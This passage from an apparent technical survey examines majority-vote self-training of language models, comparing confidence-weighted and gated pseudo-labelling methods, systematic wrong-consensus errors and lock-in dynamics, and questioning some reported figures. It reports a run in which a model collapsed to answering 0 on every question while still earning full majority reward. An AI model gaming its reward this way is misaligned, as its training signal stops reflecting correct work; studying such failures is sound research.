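Some of the numbers look wrong. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have identical standard deviations for all four methods on both MATH subsets, which is very unlikely unless somebody copied a row. The untrained Qwen3-8B scores 82.3 percent on MATH-500 but 57.7 and 45.0 percent on the two subsets. Those subsets make up just over half of the questions, so even a perfect score on the rest would give only about 74 percent overall. The untrained model's scores can't all have come from the same procedure, so the 1.3-point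 advantage over plain voting is more informative than the 21.7-point gain over the untrained model.

CoRE also learned faster. In three selected settings it reached plain voting's final accuracy in 54 to 70 percent fewer steps.

### SCOPE: confidence by step, labels by subgroup

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) weight each vote by the model's confidence in the reasoning. Their method, SCOPE, measures confidence at each token as the negative average log-probability of the few most likely tokens, which is high when the model strongly prefers one of them. It splits a rollout into steps at blank lines, averages token confidence within each step, and then averages over the steps. A short step with an uncertain deduction therefore counts as much as a long step of routine algebra.

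SCOPE then divides the 64 rollouts into subgroups. For each subgroup, it draws a sample with replacement from all 64 rollouts and takes a confidence-weighted vote on that sample. The winning answer becomes the subgroup's label, and rollouts in the subgroup get a reward of 1 if they match it and 0 otherwise. An automatic rule chooses the subgroup size by balancing agreement with the labels against the variety of labels.

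Each reward is still 0 or 1, but resampling makes the total graded because a narrow vote splits the rewards between answers. Ignoring the confidence weights, about a quarter of the subgroups resampled from Q4 would reward the wrong answer and the rest would reward the correct one. In Q3, almost every resample would choose the same wrong answer.

Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, SCOPE beat plain voting by 4.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 2.1 for Qwen3-1.7B, 1.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4.0 for Qwen3-8B. In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, label accuracy was 30.7 percent with SCOPE and 25.4 percent with plain voting. SCOPE adds about 10 percent to the computation.

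The ablations suggest that confidence weights alone add little here too. With confidence weights but no subgroups, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 16.7 on AIME 2024 and Qwen3-8B scored 47.9, against 16.5 and 47.1 for plain voting. This agrees with Mehrish and Vascon's result for the confidence-weighted vote. Subgroups without confidence weights raised the smaller model to 20.4 but the larger one only to 47.7. All of these scores come from 30 problems. The spreads reported for SCOPE and plain voting, at most 0.17 points, are far below the variation that Mehrish and Vascon found between seeds on AIME, so they probably don't measure variation between training runs.

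### PC-Dr.DPO: sharper weighting for weaker votes

PC-Dr.DPO, short for prompt-conditional distributionally robust DPO, comes from the Wang and colleagues who measured the spread of votes on AMC. It trains on pairs of rollouts, one that matches the pseudo-label and one that doesn't, and weights the pairs for a question as follows:

$$\bar w_i = \frac{\nu_i^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k \nu_k^{1/\beta}}, \qquad \beta = \beta_0\, p_1$$

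Here $\nu_i$ is near 1 if the model favours the matching rollout more than the previous step's model did, and near 0 if it favours the other rollout more. $p_1$ is the vote share and $\beta_0$ is a constant. If two pairs have $\nu$ of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\beta_0$ is 1, their weights are close to 0.6 and 0.4 after a nearly unanimous vote, and 0.73 and 0.27 after a vote with a share of 0.4. Weak votes shift the emphasis to pairs that the model already ranks in agreement with the label. The model has less left to learn from these pairs, so the update tends to shrink.

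Each step begins with the current model equal to the reference model, so every $\nu_i$ starts at 0.5 and all the weights are equal, whatever the vote. The vote share therefore has no effect if a step makes only one gradient update. With several updates per step, it starts to matter from the second one.

Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest baseline in 24 of 30 settings, with 18 wins, 4 ties and 2 settings in which every method collapsed. Replacing the vote-dependent $\beta$ with a constant lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on AMC from 45.8 to 42.0 percent, a drop of about three problems, and its score on MATH-500 from 73.3 to 72.3 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average over all six benchmarks was half a point below plain voting.

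The method also caches a question's rollouts when they first become unanimous. If a later majority disagrees, it trains on the cached rollouts instead. Removing the cache lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 58.4 to 56.3. The cache protects an early consensus from later drift, whether or not that consensus is correct.

### SpeCal: weights from hidden states

Every method so far computes its weights from answers, wording or token probabilities. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SpeCal*, use the model's hidden states, the vectors that it computes internally for each token. They average these vectors over each rollout, so that a question's 8 rollouts become 8 points in a high-dimensional space, and give the question the weight

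$$w_G = m \cdot e^{-(\eta - 0.45)^2/(2 \cdot 0.25^2)}$$

The quantity $m$ is the average squared distance of the points from their centre, and $\eta$ measures how many independent directions they spread over, as a fraction of the maximum, which is 7 for 8 points. The weight is highest when the rollouts differ clearly and mostly along about three directions. A separate weight, between 0.25 and 2, favours rollouts whose deviation from the centre lies along directions that the other rollouts share. SpeCal multiplies the advantages by both weights after GRPO's division, so the division doesn't cancel them.

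This method can give different weights to two questions with identical votes, which no function of the counts can do. In principle, that could help separate Q3 from a question with the same counts and a correct majority. But the experiments measure final accuracy and don't directly test whether high-weight questions have more accurate labels.

Across six mathematics benchmarks and three seeds, SpeCal raised the average score from 42.7 percent with plain voting to 45.6 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 47.9 to 50.3 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Rewards based on the answer key gave 46.7 and 51.1 percent. Removing any one part of the method lowered the average by 1.1 to 1.4 points. In the sensitivity tests, every setting scored between 44.1 and 45.6 percent, so SpeCal was much less sensitive to its settings than RESTRAIN.

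### Weights compared with cut-offs

The table compares average pass@1 gains over plain voting. The benchmarks and training data differ, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Method | What varies with the evidence | Main new settings | Gain over plain voting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRAIN | Weight of each answer and each question | $\sigma$, required votes, penalty | +5.2 and +8.8 |
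| CoRE | Choice of label, reward, loss weight | Similarity floor, confidence scale, self-penalty | +1.3 |
| SCOPE | Weight of each vote, share of subgroups | Balance between agreement and variety | +1.8 to +4.4 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Weight of each pair | $\beta_0$, cache weight | −0.5 to +3.1, for the three models where neither method collapsed |
| SpeCal | Advantages of questions and rollouts | Target and tolerance for spread, two limits | +2.4 and +2.9 |

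CoRE and SpeCal, the two methods trained with three seeds per setting, gained 1 to 3 points. RESTRAIN reported larger gains, but without repeating its training runs.

Two of these papers also tested hard gates. In RESTRAIN, setting the penalty to zero makes the method abstain on questions where no answer reaches 3 votes. That version scored 41.7 percent, compared with 42.1 percent when those questions stayed in training with their soft labels. Yu and colleagues conclude that discarding such questions does no harm, but it did not improve the score.

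Tang and colleagues reimplemented SCRL, Yan and colleagues' gated method, and it averaged 39.5 and 42.6 percent on mathematics for the two models, 3.2 and 5.3 points below plain voting. SpeCal beat plain voting on the same data. The comparison may be unfair to SCRL, though, because the runs used only 8 rollouts per question. If Tang and colleagues kept the original thresholds, no answer could receive a negative label, because that requires a vote share below 0.125 and a single vote out of 8 is exactly 0.125. The gate would then apply only to positive labels, and that version also scored below plain voting in Yan and colleagues' own ablation. On general reasoning questions, SCRL beat plain voting for the Llama model, with 50.0 against 36.5 percent.

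A graded weight mainly helps questions like Q4, where Yan and colleagues' gate discards the correct label but RESTRAIN's soft labels still push the model slightly toward it. Graded weights also add more settings to choose, and on truly unlabelled questions nobody can check which values work. A developer can reason in advance about what a vote-share threshold of 0.5 means, but a bell-curve width of 0.5 has no such plain meaning. In RESTRAIN's case, doubling that width took the model from its best score to below its starting point.

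## Confident systematic errors that pass the gate

Q3's wrong label got 44 of 64 votes, so any gate or weight computed only from vote counts treats it as reliable. This is a systematic error, meaning that the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. Gates are much better at removing labels that are wrong because of bad luck in sampling.

### Wrong modal answers and unlucky votes

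Wang and colleagues, who developed PC-Dr.DPO, separate systematic errors from bad luck with a simple model. A question has two possible answers, each rollout is correct with probability $\rho$, and an odd number $m$ of independent rollouts vote, so there are no ties. The modal answer is right if $\rho$ is above one half and wrong if it is below. Let $B$ be 1 if the modal answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, let $V$ be the probability that the vote misses the modal answer, and let $U$ be the probability that the majority label is wrong. Then

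$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V$$

If the modal answer is right, the label is wrong only when the vote selects a different answer, so $U = V$. If the modal answer is wrong, the label is wrong whenever the vote selects it, so $U = 1 - V$. The formula combines these two cases.

Extra rollouts change only $V$. If $\rho$ is at least $\gamma$ away from one half, the modal answer leads by at least $2\gamma$, and the bound from earlier (whose proof never needed the leading answer to be correct) gives $V \le e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. Therefore

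$$\rho \ge \tfrac12 + \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; U \le e^{-2m\gamma^2}, \qquad \rho \le \tfrac12 - \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; U \ge 1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

Suppose a rollout has a 40 percent chance of being correct, so $\gamma$ is 0.1. With 65 rollouts the exponential is $e^{-1.3} \approx 0.27$, and the majority label is wrong at least 73 percent of the time. If the chance is 30 percent, the exponential is about 0.006 and the label is wrong more than 99 percent of the time. These are lower bounds, and the exact probability of a wrong label in the 40 percent case is about 95 percent (see the table).

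| Rollouts in the vote | Label is wrong if 60% of rollouts are correct | Label is wrong if 40% of rollouts are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 17 | 20% | 80% |
| 33 | 12% | 88% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% |

On questions with two possible answers, voting helps when the model is right more often than not, and it hurts by the same amount when the model is wrong more often than not. Having more possible answers doesn't avoid this problem, because when the most common answer is wrong, a vote for a different answer may be wrong too.

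As the number of rollouts grows, the share of wrong labels across many questions approaches the share of questions with a wrong modal answer, not zero. Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC, and found that more rollouts made the labels and the model's progress steadier. They argue that nobody can generally identify a wrong modal answer without outside supervision, and designed PC-Dr.DPO to limit only the effects of sampling error.

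### What a margin threshold removes

A margin threshold rejects close votes, where most sampling errors occur. The table shows two thresholds for votes of 65 rollouts on two-answer questions. A margin above 0.125 requires a split of at least 37 to 28, and a margin above 0.25 requires at least 41 to 24.

| Chance that a rollout is correct | Label wrong without a gate | Passes at 0.125 | Label wrong among votes that pass at 0.125 | Passes at 0.25 |
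|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | under 0.1% | 99% | under 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 5.1% | 74% | 0.6% | 36% |
| 40% | 94.9% | 74% | 99.4% | 36% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 99% | over 99.9% | 91% |

The gate removes almost all the wrong labels on the 60 percent question but makes the labels slightly worse on the 40 percent question. There, the correct answer occasionally wins the vote by luck, but usually by a small margin, so the gate discards the few correct labels.

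The pass rates are a bigger problem, because a margin gate favours wrong answers with large leads over correct answers with small ones. A question the model gets right 60 percent of the time passes the lower threshold less often than one it gets right 30 percent of the time, because the wrong answer to the second question has a larger lead. Raising the threshold to 0.25 widens the difference, with the first question passing 36 percent of the time and the second 91 percent.

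Whether a gate improves the labels overall depends on how the votes are distributed in the training set. Let $\alpha$ be the share of questions with a wrong majority label, which is nearly the share with a systematic error when the votes are large. Let $q_w$ be the fraction of wrong labels that pass the gate and $q_r$ the fraction of right ones. The error rate $E$ among admitted questions satisfies

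$$\frac{E}{1-E} = \frac{q_w}{q_r}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The gate multiplies the odds that a label is wrong by the ratio of the pass rate for wrong labels to the pass rate for correct labels. It affects label accuracy only through this ratio, however sophisticated the rule is.

| Share of wrong labels before the gate | Wrong labels pass a quarter as often as right ones | Half as often | Equally often | A third more often |
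|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 10% | 18% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 57% |
| 70% | 37% | 54% | 70% | 76% |

If a model makes systematic errors on 70 percent of questions, a gate can pass wrong labels half as often as right ones and still let through more wrong labels than right ones. Gates therefore work least well on hard benchmarks, where people most want to use them. The damage to training may not be proportional to the error rate, because errors on different questions can partly cancel within a large batch.

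### How often high agreement is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* measured this on a larger scale than the 50-question comparison of confidence measures described earlier. In its main experiment, 53 students in a graduate computer science course sampled three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 394 questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, 50 times per question at temperature 1.0. Several students often sampled the same question, and the experiment produced 265,000 samples in total.

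The table gives results for GPQA. Its two pass-rate columns are calculated from the published figures, with 80 percent agreement as the gate. Calibration error is the average gap between agreement and accuracy, so a value of 0.41 means they differ by 41 percentage points on average.

| Model and prompt | Majority wrong, all results | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong among these | Wrong majorities that pass | Right majorities that pass | Calibration error |
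|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct answer | 60% | 50% | 50% | 42% | 63% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 48% | 62% | 36% | 47% | 76% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 59% | 28% | 39% | 73% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 52% | 77% | 48% | 71% | 83% | 0.41 |

An 80 percent threshold is much stricter than the gates in most training experiments, but it still admitted between 39 and 71 percent of the wrong majorities. For the full GPT-4.1, it lowered the error rate only from 52 to 48 percent. That model's answers agreed with each other more than the mini version's did, but it was no more accurate. A smaller repeat with a recorded model version found the same pattern. Average agreement was 89 percent for the full model and 82 percent for the mini version, and majority accuracy was 48 percent for both.

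The highest error rates come from prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Training experiments with majority votes nearly always use such reasoning, so the 28 percent figure is probably the most relevant one in the table. But GPT-4.1 mini is stronger than most models in gating experiments, and the two smaller models that Bahuguna tested on the same benchmark were wrong much more often at their highest agreement levels.

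Multiple-choice questions probably overstate the problem for mathematics, because they confine wrong votes to a few options and let a model favour certain option positions. The audit tested for position bias by shuffling the options on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent, and it chose the same content in every ordering on only 35 percent of the questions. The sample is small and the confidence intervals overlap, but some of the agreement seems to come from an option's position rather than its content. Voting over shuffled options might therefore expose some systematic errors, though only on multiple-choice questions.

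On AIME, where an answer can be any integer from 0 to 999, agreement predicted correctness better than it did on GPQA. Its rank correlation with correctness was 0.47 to 0.59 for the two smaller models, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 on GPQA. For the full GPT-4.1, it was only 0.31 on AIME and 0.20 on GPQA. Confident errors on AIME were often less stable, with no single wrong integer recurring from one student's run to the next.

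Many of the GPQA errors recurred across students. On 28 percent of the questions, the full GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them, meaning that at least 80 percent of the samples agreed and at most 30 percent were correct. Each question had only about 2.5 students on average, so "every student" often means two or three. Some of these questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, which would make the models look worse than they are.

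### Why wrong answers agree

A wrong answer might win the majority because the model consistently prefers it, or because the rollouts in a particular run depend on each other. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to measure how much of the agreement on wrong answers a stable preference can explain.

They used the audit's published data. For each run on a question, they estimated from the other runs how often the model gives the correct answer and each wrong one. They then simulated votes in which every sample independently follows those rates, and compared the level of agreement in the simulated wrong majorities with that in the real ones.

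For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulations reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78 percent on AIME. Simulations that spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers reproduced only 34 to 55 percent, so the preference for particular wrong answers accounts for much of the agreement. Zhang and colleagues also simulated GPQA with every question set to the same average difficulty. In three of four comparisons, at most 0.6 percent of the simulated majorities were wrong, compared with 42 to 60 percent of the real ones. Wrong majorities are common because a model's mistakes concentrate on particular questions.

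They then sampled five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with four runs of 32 votes per question. A fixed preference reproduced essentially all of the agreement for every model on both benchmarks. Wrong majorities in these models seem to come from independent draws from a lopsided distribution, as in Wang and colleagues' model when $B$ is 1 and $V$ is small, so another batch of rollouts would mostly produce the same wrong label.

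The difference between the GPT-4.1 models and the open ones may come from the procedure rather than the models. The students in the audit wrote their own prompts, so a model's preferences may have shifted between runs, whereas the open models all followed one fixed procedure. When Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary between runs, their simulation more than accounted for the remaining agreement. They can't separate the effects of model family and procedure, and their method doesn't identify why a model prefers a wrong answer.

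### A model that answered 0

Training itself can also produce systematic errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Sixteen rollouts voted on each question, and the update used eight of them. The training set included only questions that the untrained model got right in some but not all of 16 attempts, so every question was within its ability. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

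By step 846 the model was giving 0 as its final answer to every question. In one rollout, it correctly calculated that a sugar solution of a given concentration required 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. In another, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque and friction, then again answered 0. Both rollouts received the full majority reward of 1 because all the rollouts gave the same answer.

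A unanimous vote has a share of 1, a margin of 1 and an answer entropy of 0, so it passes any gate that requires a minimum level of agreement. Its advantages are also all zero, so the reward can't move the model away from an answer it has settled on. An upper limit on vote share, like the one in Fang and colleagues' method, would reject these questions, but by then no others would remain to train on.

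The collapse can be detected by comparing answers across questions, but not by looking at any one question alone. Questions about a sucrose mass and a wheel's speed have no reason to share an answer, and neither do the mathematics questions to which Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered "1" in the case described earlier. Without an answer key, a developer could count how often the same final answer wins the vote on unrelated questions and stop training when the count rises sharply. This check would miss an ordinary misconception like the one in Q3, where the wrong answer is specific to the question.

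The reasoning in the rollouts also contained the right answers, but the vote did not use it. A gate that checked whether the reasoning supported the conclusion would probably have caught this case, but it would need a judge, whose errors might resemble the model's own. Wang and colleagues observed a more ordinary version of the same failure on AIME 2025, where a small model's votes became almost unanimous while its labels stayed almost entirely wrong.

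### A second vote from an altered model

If a preference for a wrong answer is less robust than a preference for the right one, changing the model slightly might expose it. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, built a training method on this idea. For each question, one step runs as follows:

1. The current model, which they call the anchor, answers the question $G$ times.

2. A copy of the model takes one training step on those answers with a loss of $-\log(1-p)$ for each token, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave the token. This lowers the probability of the tokens that the model was most sure of, a process Du and colleagues call temporary unlearning.

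3. The altered copy, the explorer, answers the question another $G$ times. The method discards the copy after the step, so the unlearning never directly changes the model in training.

4. Each answer $a$ gets a score from its vote shares $p_0(a)$ among the anchor's rollouts and $p_1(a)$ among the explorer's. The answer with the highest score becomes the pseudo-label:

$$S(a) = \frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a) + p_1(a)}$$

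5. Rollouts that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1. If the anchor's own majority answer lost, rollouts that match it get 0.5, and all other rollouts get 0.

The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which is high only if both are reasonably high. An answer that appears in only one of the two votes scores 0. The explorer's rollouts always count in the vote, but they enter the update only when the anchor's vote share has averaged more than half over recent steps.

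Under the scoring rule, the answer with the smaller value of $1/p_0 + 1/p_1$ has the higher harmonic mean. Suppose that $G$ is 64 and the first vote is Q3's, with 16 votes for the correct answer and 44 for the wrong one. If the correct answer gets 16 votes again in the second vote, its sum is 4 + 4 = 8. The wrong answer's first term is 64/44, or about 1.45, so the correct answer wins only if the wrong answer's second term exceeds 6.55, which means 9 votes or fewer. Unlearning would therefore have to remove about four fifths of the explorer's wrong votes and none of its correct ones.

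A close vote is much easier to overturn. If a wrong answer leads by 26 votes to 22, a second vote of 24 to 20 for the correct answer is enough to reverse the result. Dual Consensus should therefore change labels mainly in near-ties, which it can still use for training, whereas a margin gate would reject them. But it is unlikely to correct a decisive systematic error unless the unlearning step affects wrong reasoning far more than right reasoning.

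Successfully correcting Q3 would have only a moderate effect. If only the 64 anchor rollouts entered the update, GRPO would give the 16 correct ones an advantage of +1.54, the 44 with the old majority answer −0.36 and the 4 scattered ones −2.25. The 0.5 reward reduces the penalty on the old majority answer, which is sensible if the second vote was mistaken but slows the correction of a real error. Under plain majority voting, the correct rollouts would get −1.48, so this would still be a large improvement.

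Du and colleagues trained three models on about 14,000 mathematics questions and tested them on eight benchmarks. The table gives average pass@1 in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Plain majority voting | Dual Consensus | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |

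Dual Consensus beat plain voting by at most a point for the two Qwen models and by 3.6 points for the Llama model. For the largest model, it closed only about a fifth of the gap between plain voting and the answer key. More than half of the Llama gain comes from two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, where plain voting had left the model worse than before training. The method may therefore have prevented some of the damage from majority voting without correcting many confident errors. Each score averages 16 sampled answers per question, which doesn't capture how much the results would vary between training runs. The method also generates twice as many rollouts for a given vote size and adds a training step for the copy.

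### Agreement between different models

Models with different training are less likely to share a mistake, so their agreement is better evidence than one model's agreement with itself. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested this by choosing among 12 candidate answers from Qwen3-235B, either by a vote of the candidates or by a vote of four models from different developers that each solved the problem once. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 36.7 percent with the candidates' vote to 56.7 percent with the panel's, a gain of six problems out of 30 and the most that any selection from those candidates could achieve. On GPQA it rose only from 33.3 to 35.9 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on AIME, but they did on 3 percent of GPQA questions and 14 percent of questions in MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten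 options. The audit of self-consistency found a similar overlap on GPQA between GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50 to 71 percent of cases, compared with 27 to 38 percent expected from how often each model chose each option, although the difference was not significant for one of the three. Liu's experiment selected answers from large models and did not train on them, so the gain for a small model in training is unknown. Using other models to supply the votes also adds outside supervision, which Wang and colleagues say a wrong modal answer requires.

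## Fixed and adaptive thresholds over the course of training

A gate compares the vote with a cut-off, and majority-vote training shifts that vote by making the majority answer more likely with each update. A question that fails a fixed cut-off early in training may therefore pass it later without any new evidence that its answer is right.

Take Q2, where a wrong answer leads by 20 votes to 10. Suppose every answer has its own logit, a score that determines how probable the answer is. If the reward has its mean subtracted but no division by the standard deviation, one update raises the logit of the majority answer relative to that of another answer $a$ by

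$$\eta\,p_1\,(1 - p_1 + p_a)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $p_1$ and $p_a$ are the two vote shares. Only vote shares appear in the formula, so a wrong majority gains exactly as fast as a right one. With a step of 0.1, and if the same answer keeps winning, plain voting takes about a dozen updates to raise Q2's wrong answer from a share of 0.31 to 0.375. At that point the question passes Yan and colleagues' gate. A hard gate delays this, because Q2 gets no positive reward while it fails, but penalties on its rare answers and updates from other questions can still raise the share.

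### Agreement without accuracy

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 twice, once with majority-vote rewards and once with the answer key, and tracked the vote share. The vote share rose much faster with majority-vote rewards, but accuracy did not keep up and levelled off at around step 125, soon after the vote share reached its ceiling. In their main results, the model reached 22.1 percent with majority-vote rewards and 62.7 percent with the key. The higher figure is not a fair target because it partly reflects learning the answers to the 30 test problems, but the difference in vote share is still informative.

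Training with the answer key probably raises agreement among rollouts more slowly than training with majority votes, for two reasons. When the majority is wrong, training with the key must lower that answer's vote share before the correct answer can take over. And when no rollout is correct, every reward is 0 and the question contributes nothing, whereas majority voting always selects an answer to reinforce.

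Token-level confidence also drifts during training. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AMC, the whole distribution of the model's confidence in its rollouts shifted upward until about step 100. A fixed log-probability threshold would therefore have admitted more rollouts over time, just as a fixed vote threshold does.

Graded weights have a similar problem if they depend on the current vote. *AQA-TTRL* (2025), a method for questions about audio recordings, multiplies the normalised advantages by $e^{p_1}$, a weight between 1 and about 2.7. It does this after GRPO's division, so the weight doesn't cancel. At the start, Q2's weight would be 1.37 and Q1's 2.12. Once both questions have a vote share of 0.95, both weights are 2.59 and no longer indicate which question was doubtful.

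### The law of the early race

The answer a model settles on for a question may be decided long before that answer's vote share looks high. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability that the initial runner-up overtakes the leading answer. They study questions with single-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, so the probability of each answer can be computed directly from the model's logits.

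Let $\zeta$ be the gap between the logits of the two leading answers, and let time $t$ be the number of updates multiplied by the step $\eta$. When the answers are nearly tied, the gap behaves approximately as

$$d\zeta = r\,\zeta\,dt + \sqrt{\eta\,v}\;dB$$

The first term is the feedback: an answer that is ahead wins more votes, so its lead grows in proportion to its size, at a rate $r$. The second term is sampling noise, where $v$ is the variance from a single vote and $dB$ is a random increment. With $I(t)$ as the total of $r$ up to time $t$, dividing out the growth gives

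$$e^{-I(t)}\,\zeta(t) = \zeta_0 + \sqrt{\eta}\int_0^t e^{-I(s)}\sqrt{v(s)}\;dB_s$$

The left side always has the same sign as the gap, so the right side determines who wins. The integral approaches a normal variable with variance $\bar\sigma^2 = \int_0^\infty v\,e^{-2I}\,dt$. The runner-up wins if this noise outweighs the leader's initial gap $\zeta_0$:

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

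where $\Phi^c(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The factor $e^{-2I}$ makes late noise count for very little, which is why the race is decided early. Hwang and colleagues prove the law for the limit of small steps.

With only two possible answers, $r$ and $v$ stay constant while the answers are tied, so $\bar\sigma^2 = v/2r$. This gives $\bar\sigma \approx 0.49$ for votes of 8 rollouts and 0.28 for votes of 64. The table applies the law with a step of 0.1.

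| Initial probabilities of the two answers | Runner-up wins, 8 rollouts per vote | Runner-up wins, 64 rollouts per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 40% | 33% |
| 52% and 48% | 30% | 18% |
| 55% and 45% | 10% | 1% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

In this simple case, chance matters only when the true margin is below about 0.1, and a margin gate at 0.125 would usually reject such questions. Under this law, a smaller learning rate makes the runner-up less likely to overtake the initial leader, which helps if the leader is right and hurts if the runner-up is right.

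### What happens in a real network

A language model's answers share parameters, so training can't move their logits one at a time. An update that lowers a rarely chosen option F also shifts options B and D, usually by different amounts. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover and measure it before training with a kernel, a table of how much a push on each answer's logit moves every other logit. Spillover adds a shift $B$ to the gap, so the numerator in the law becomes $\zeta_0 + B$, and the noise term also changes slightly. If $B$ is negative and large enough in magnitude, the runner-up is more likely to win even though it starts behind.

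To test this, they chose 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro for each of three models: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before any training, they measured each question's kernel, simulated its race and fixed the predictions. They then did almost 13,000 training runs, each on a single question, and stopped each run when a letter reached a probability of 0.95.

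The simulations predicted whether the initial leader would win better than a logistic regression on the initial gap, top probability and entropy, even though only the regression had been fitted to the outcomes. The simulations' Brier scores (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) were 0.12 to 0.16, which was 0.057 to 0.084 lower than the regression's. On questions where only two answers had a chance of winning, the formula with spillover did almost as well as the simulations. The formula without spillover did much worse, and fitted the simulations or outcomes only if the step was made 12 to 40 times larger. The predicted probabilities were not well calibrated for some models, and Hwang and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

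In another experiment they trained up to 64 questions together, which is closer to real test-time training. The initial leader won on 68 percent of the questions in sets of 64, compared with 83 percent when each question was trained alone. Updates from other questions therefore have a considerable effect on which answer wins a close race. Once a question locks in an answer, the answer seems to stay the same. They continued training some sets for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 locked-in questions changed its answer.

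A gate that requires high agreement would therefore mostly act after the races are decided, so a gate meant to influence them has to act in the first updates. This is an inference, since the experiments did not include a gate. The models also answered with a letter without reasoning first, and the training left out GRPO's clipping. Whether the law holds for long solutions with open-ended answers is unknown.

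### Correct answers that disappear

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same kind of lock-in in ordinary test-time training with reasoning. Their main signal is the flip rate, which measures how often a question's majority answer has changed recently:

$$\text{FR}_t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_s \neq \hat a_{s-1}]$$

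Here $\hat a_s$ is the majority answer at step $s$, and $W$ is 5. If the last six majority answers were 12, 15, 15, 12, 12 and 12, the answer changed twice in five steps, so the flip rate is 0.4. Computing it requires no answer key.

In their runs, the flip rate typically rose early and then collapsed, and accuracy fell only afterwards. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1 percent of rollouts while the flip rate was high and in 3.3 percent after it collapsed. They call the early phase the correct-answer extinction window because it is the last period in which the correct answer has enough votes to recover. It lasted about a third of training on MATH-500 and less on AIME.

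A low flip rate by itself is therefore ambiguous, because the majority answer stops changing both when a model has learned the right answer and when it has unlearned it.

### How many questions get worse

Lin and colleagues compared three models' accuracy on each question in MATH-500 and AIME 2025 at the start and end of plain majority-vote training. The models reliably solved 44.5 percent of the questions throughout, got worse on 21.6 percent, and learned to solve only 0.7 percent, so degraded questions outnumbered learned ones by 31 to 1. They conclude that most of the reported gains come from making the model more consistent on questions it could already solve.

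The ratio depends heavily on the definitions. A question counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 0.5 or more and falls by more than 0.2. It counts as learned only if its accuracy starts below 0.15 and ends at 0.5 or more. A question that improves from 0.2 to 0.9 is therefore "marginal stable", a category described as showing no significant change. The categories also overlap, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.65 fits both "degraded" and "stable always right".

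On MATH-500, 53.8 percent of questions degraded for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B. These figures imply that Llama's MATH-500 questions account for nearly four fifths of all degraded cases.

The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's accuracy scores. The degraded questions lost 0.63 in accuracy on average, so they ended at 0.37 at best. Even if every other category contributed as much as it could, final accuracy would be at most about 31 percent, but the reported pass@1 is 52.1 percent, up from 43.9 before training. Pass@1 is the average of the per-question accuracies, so it can't rise while more than half of the questions get much worse and almost none improve. The pass@1 may come from an earlier checkpoint, or the two measures may score answers differently. Some questions do seem to degrade, since majority-vote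 training has collapsed in several other studies, but the 21.6 percent figure is not reliable.

### TTRL-Guard

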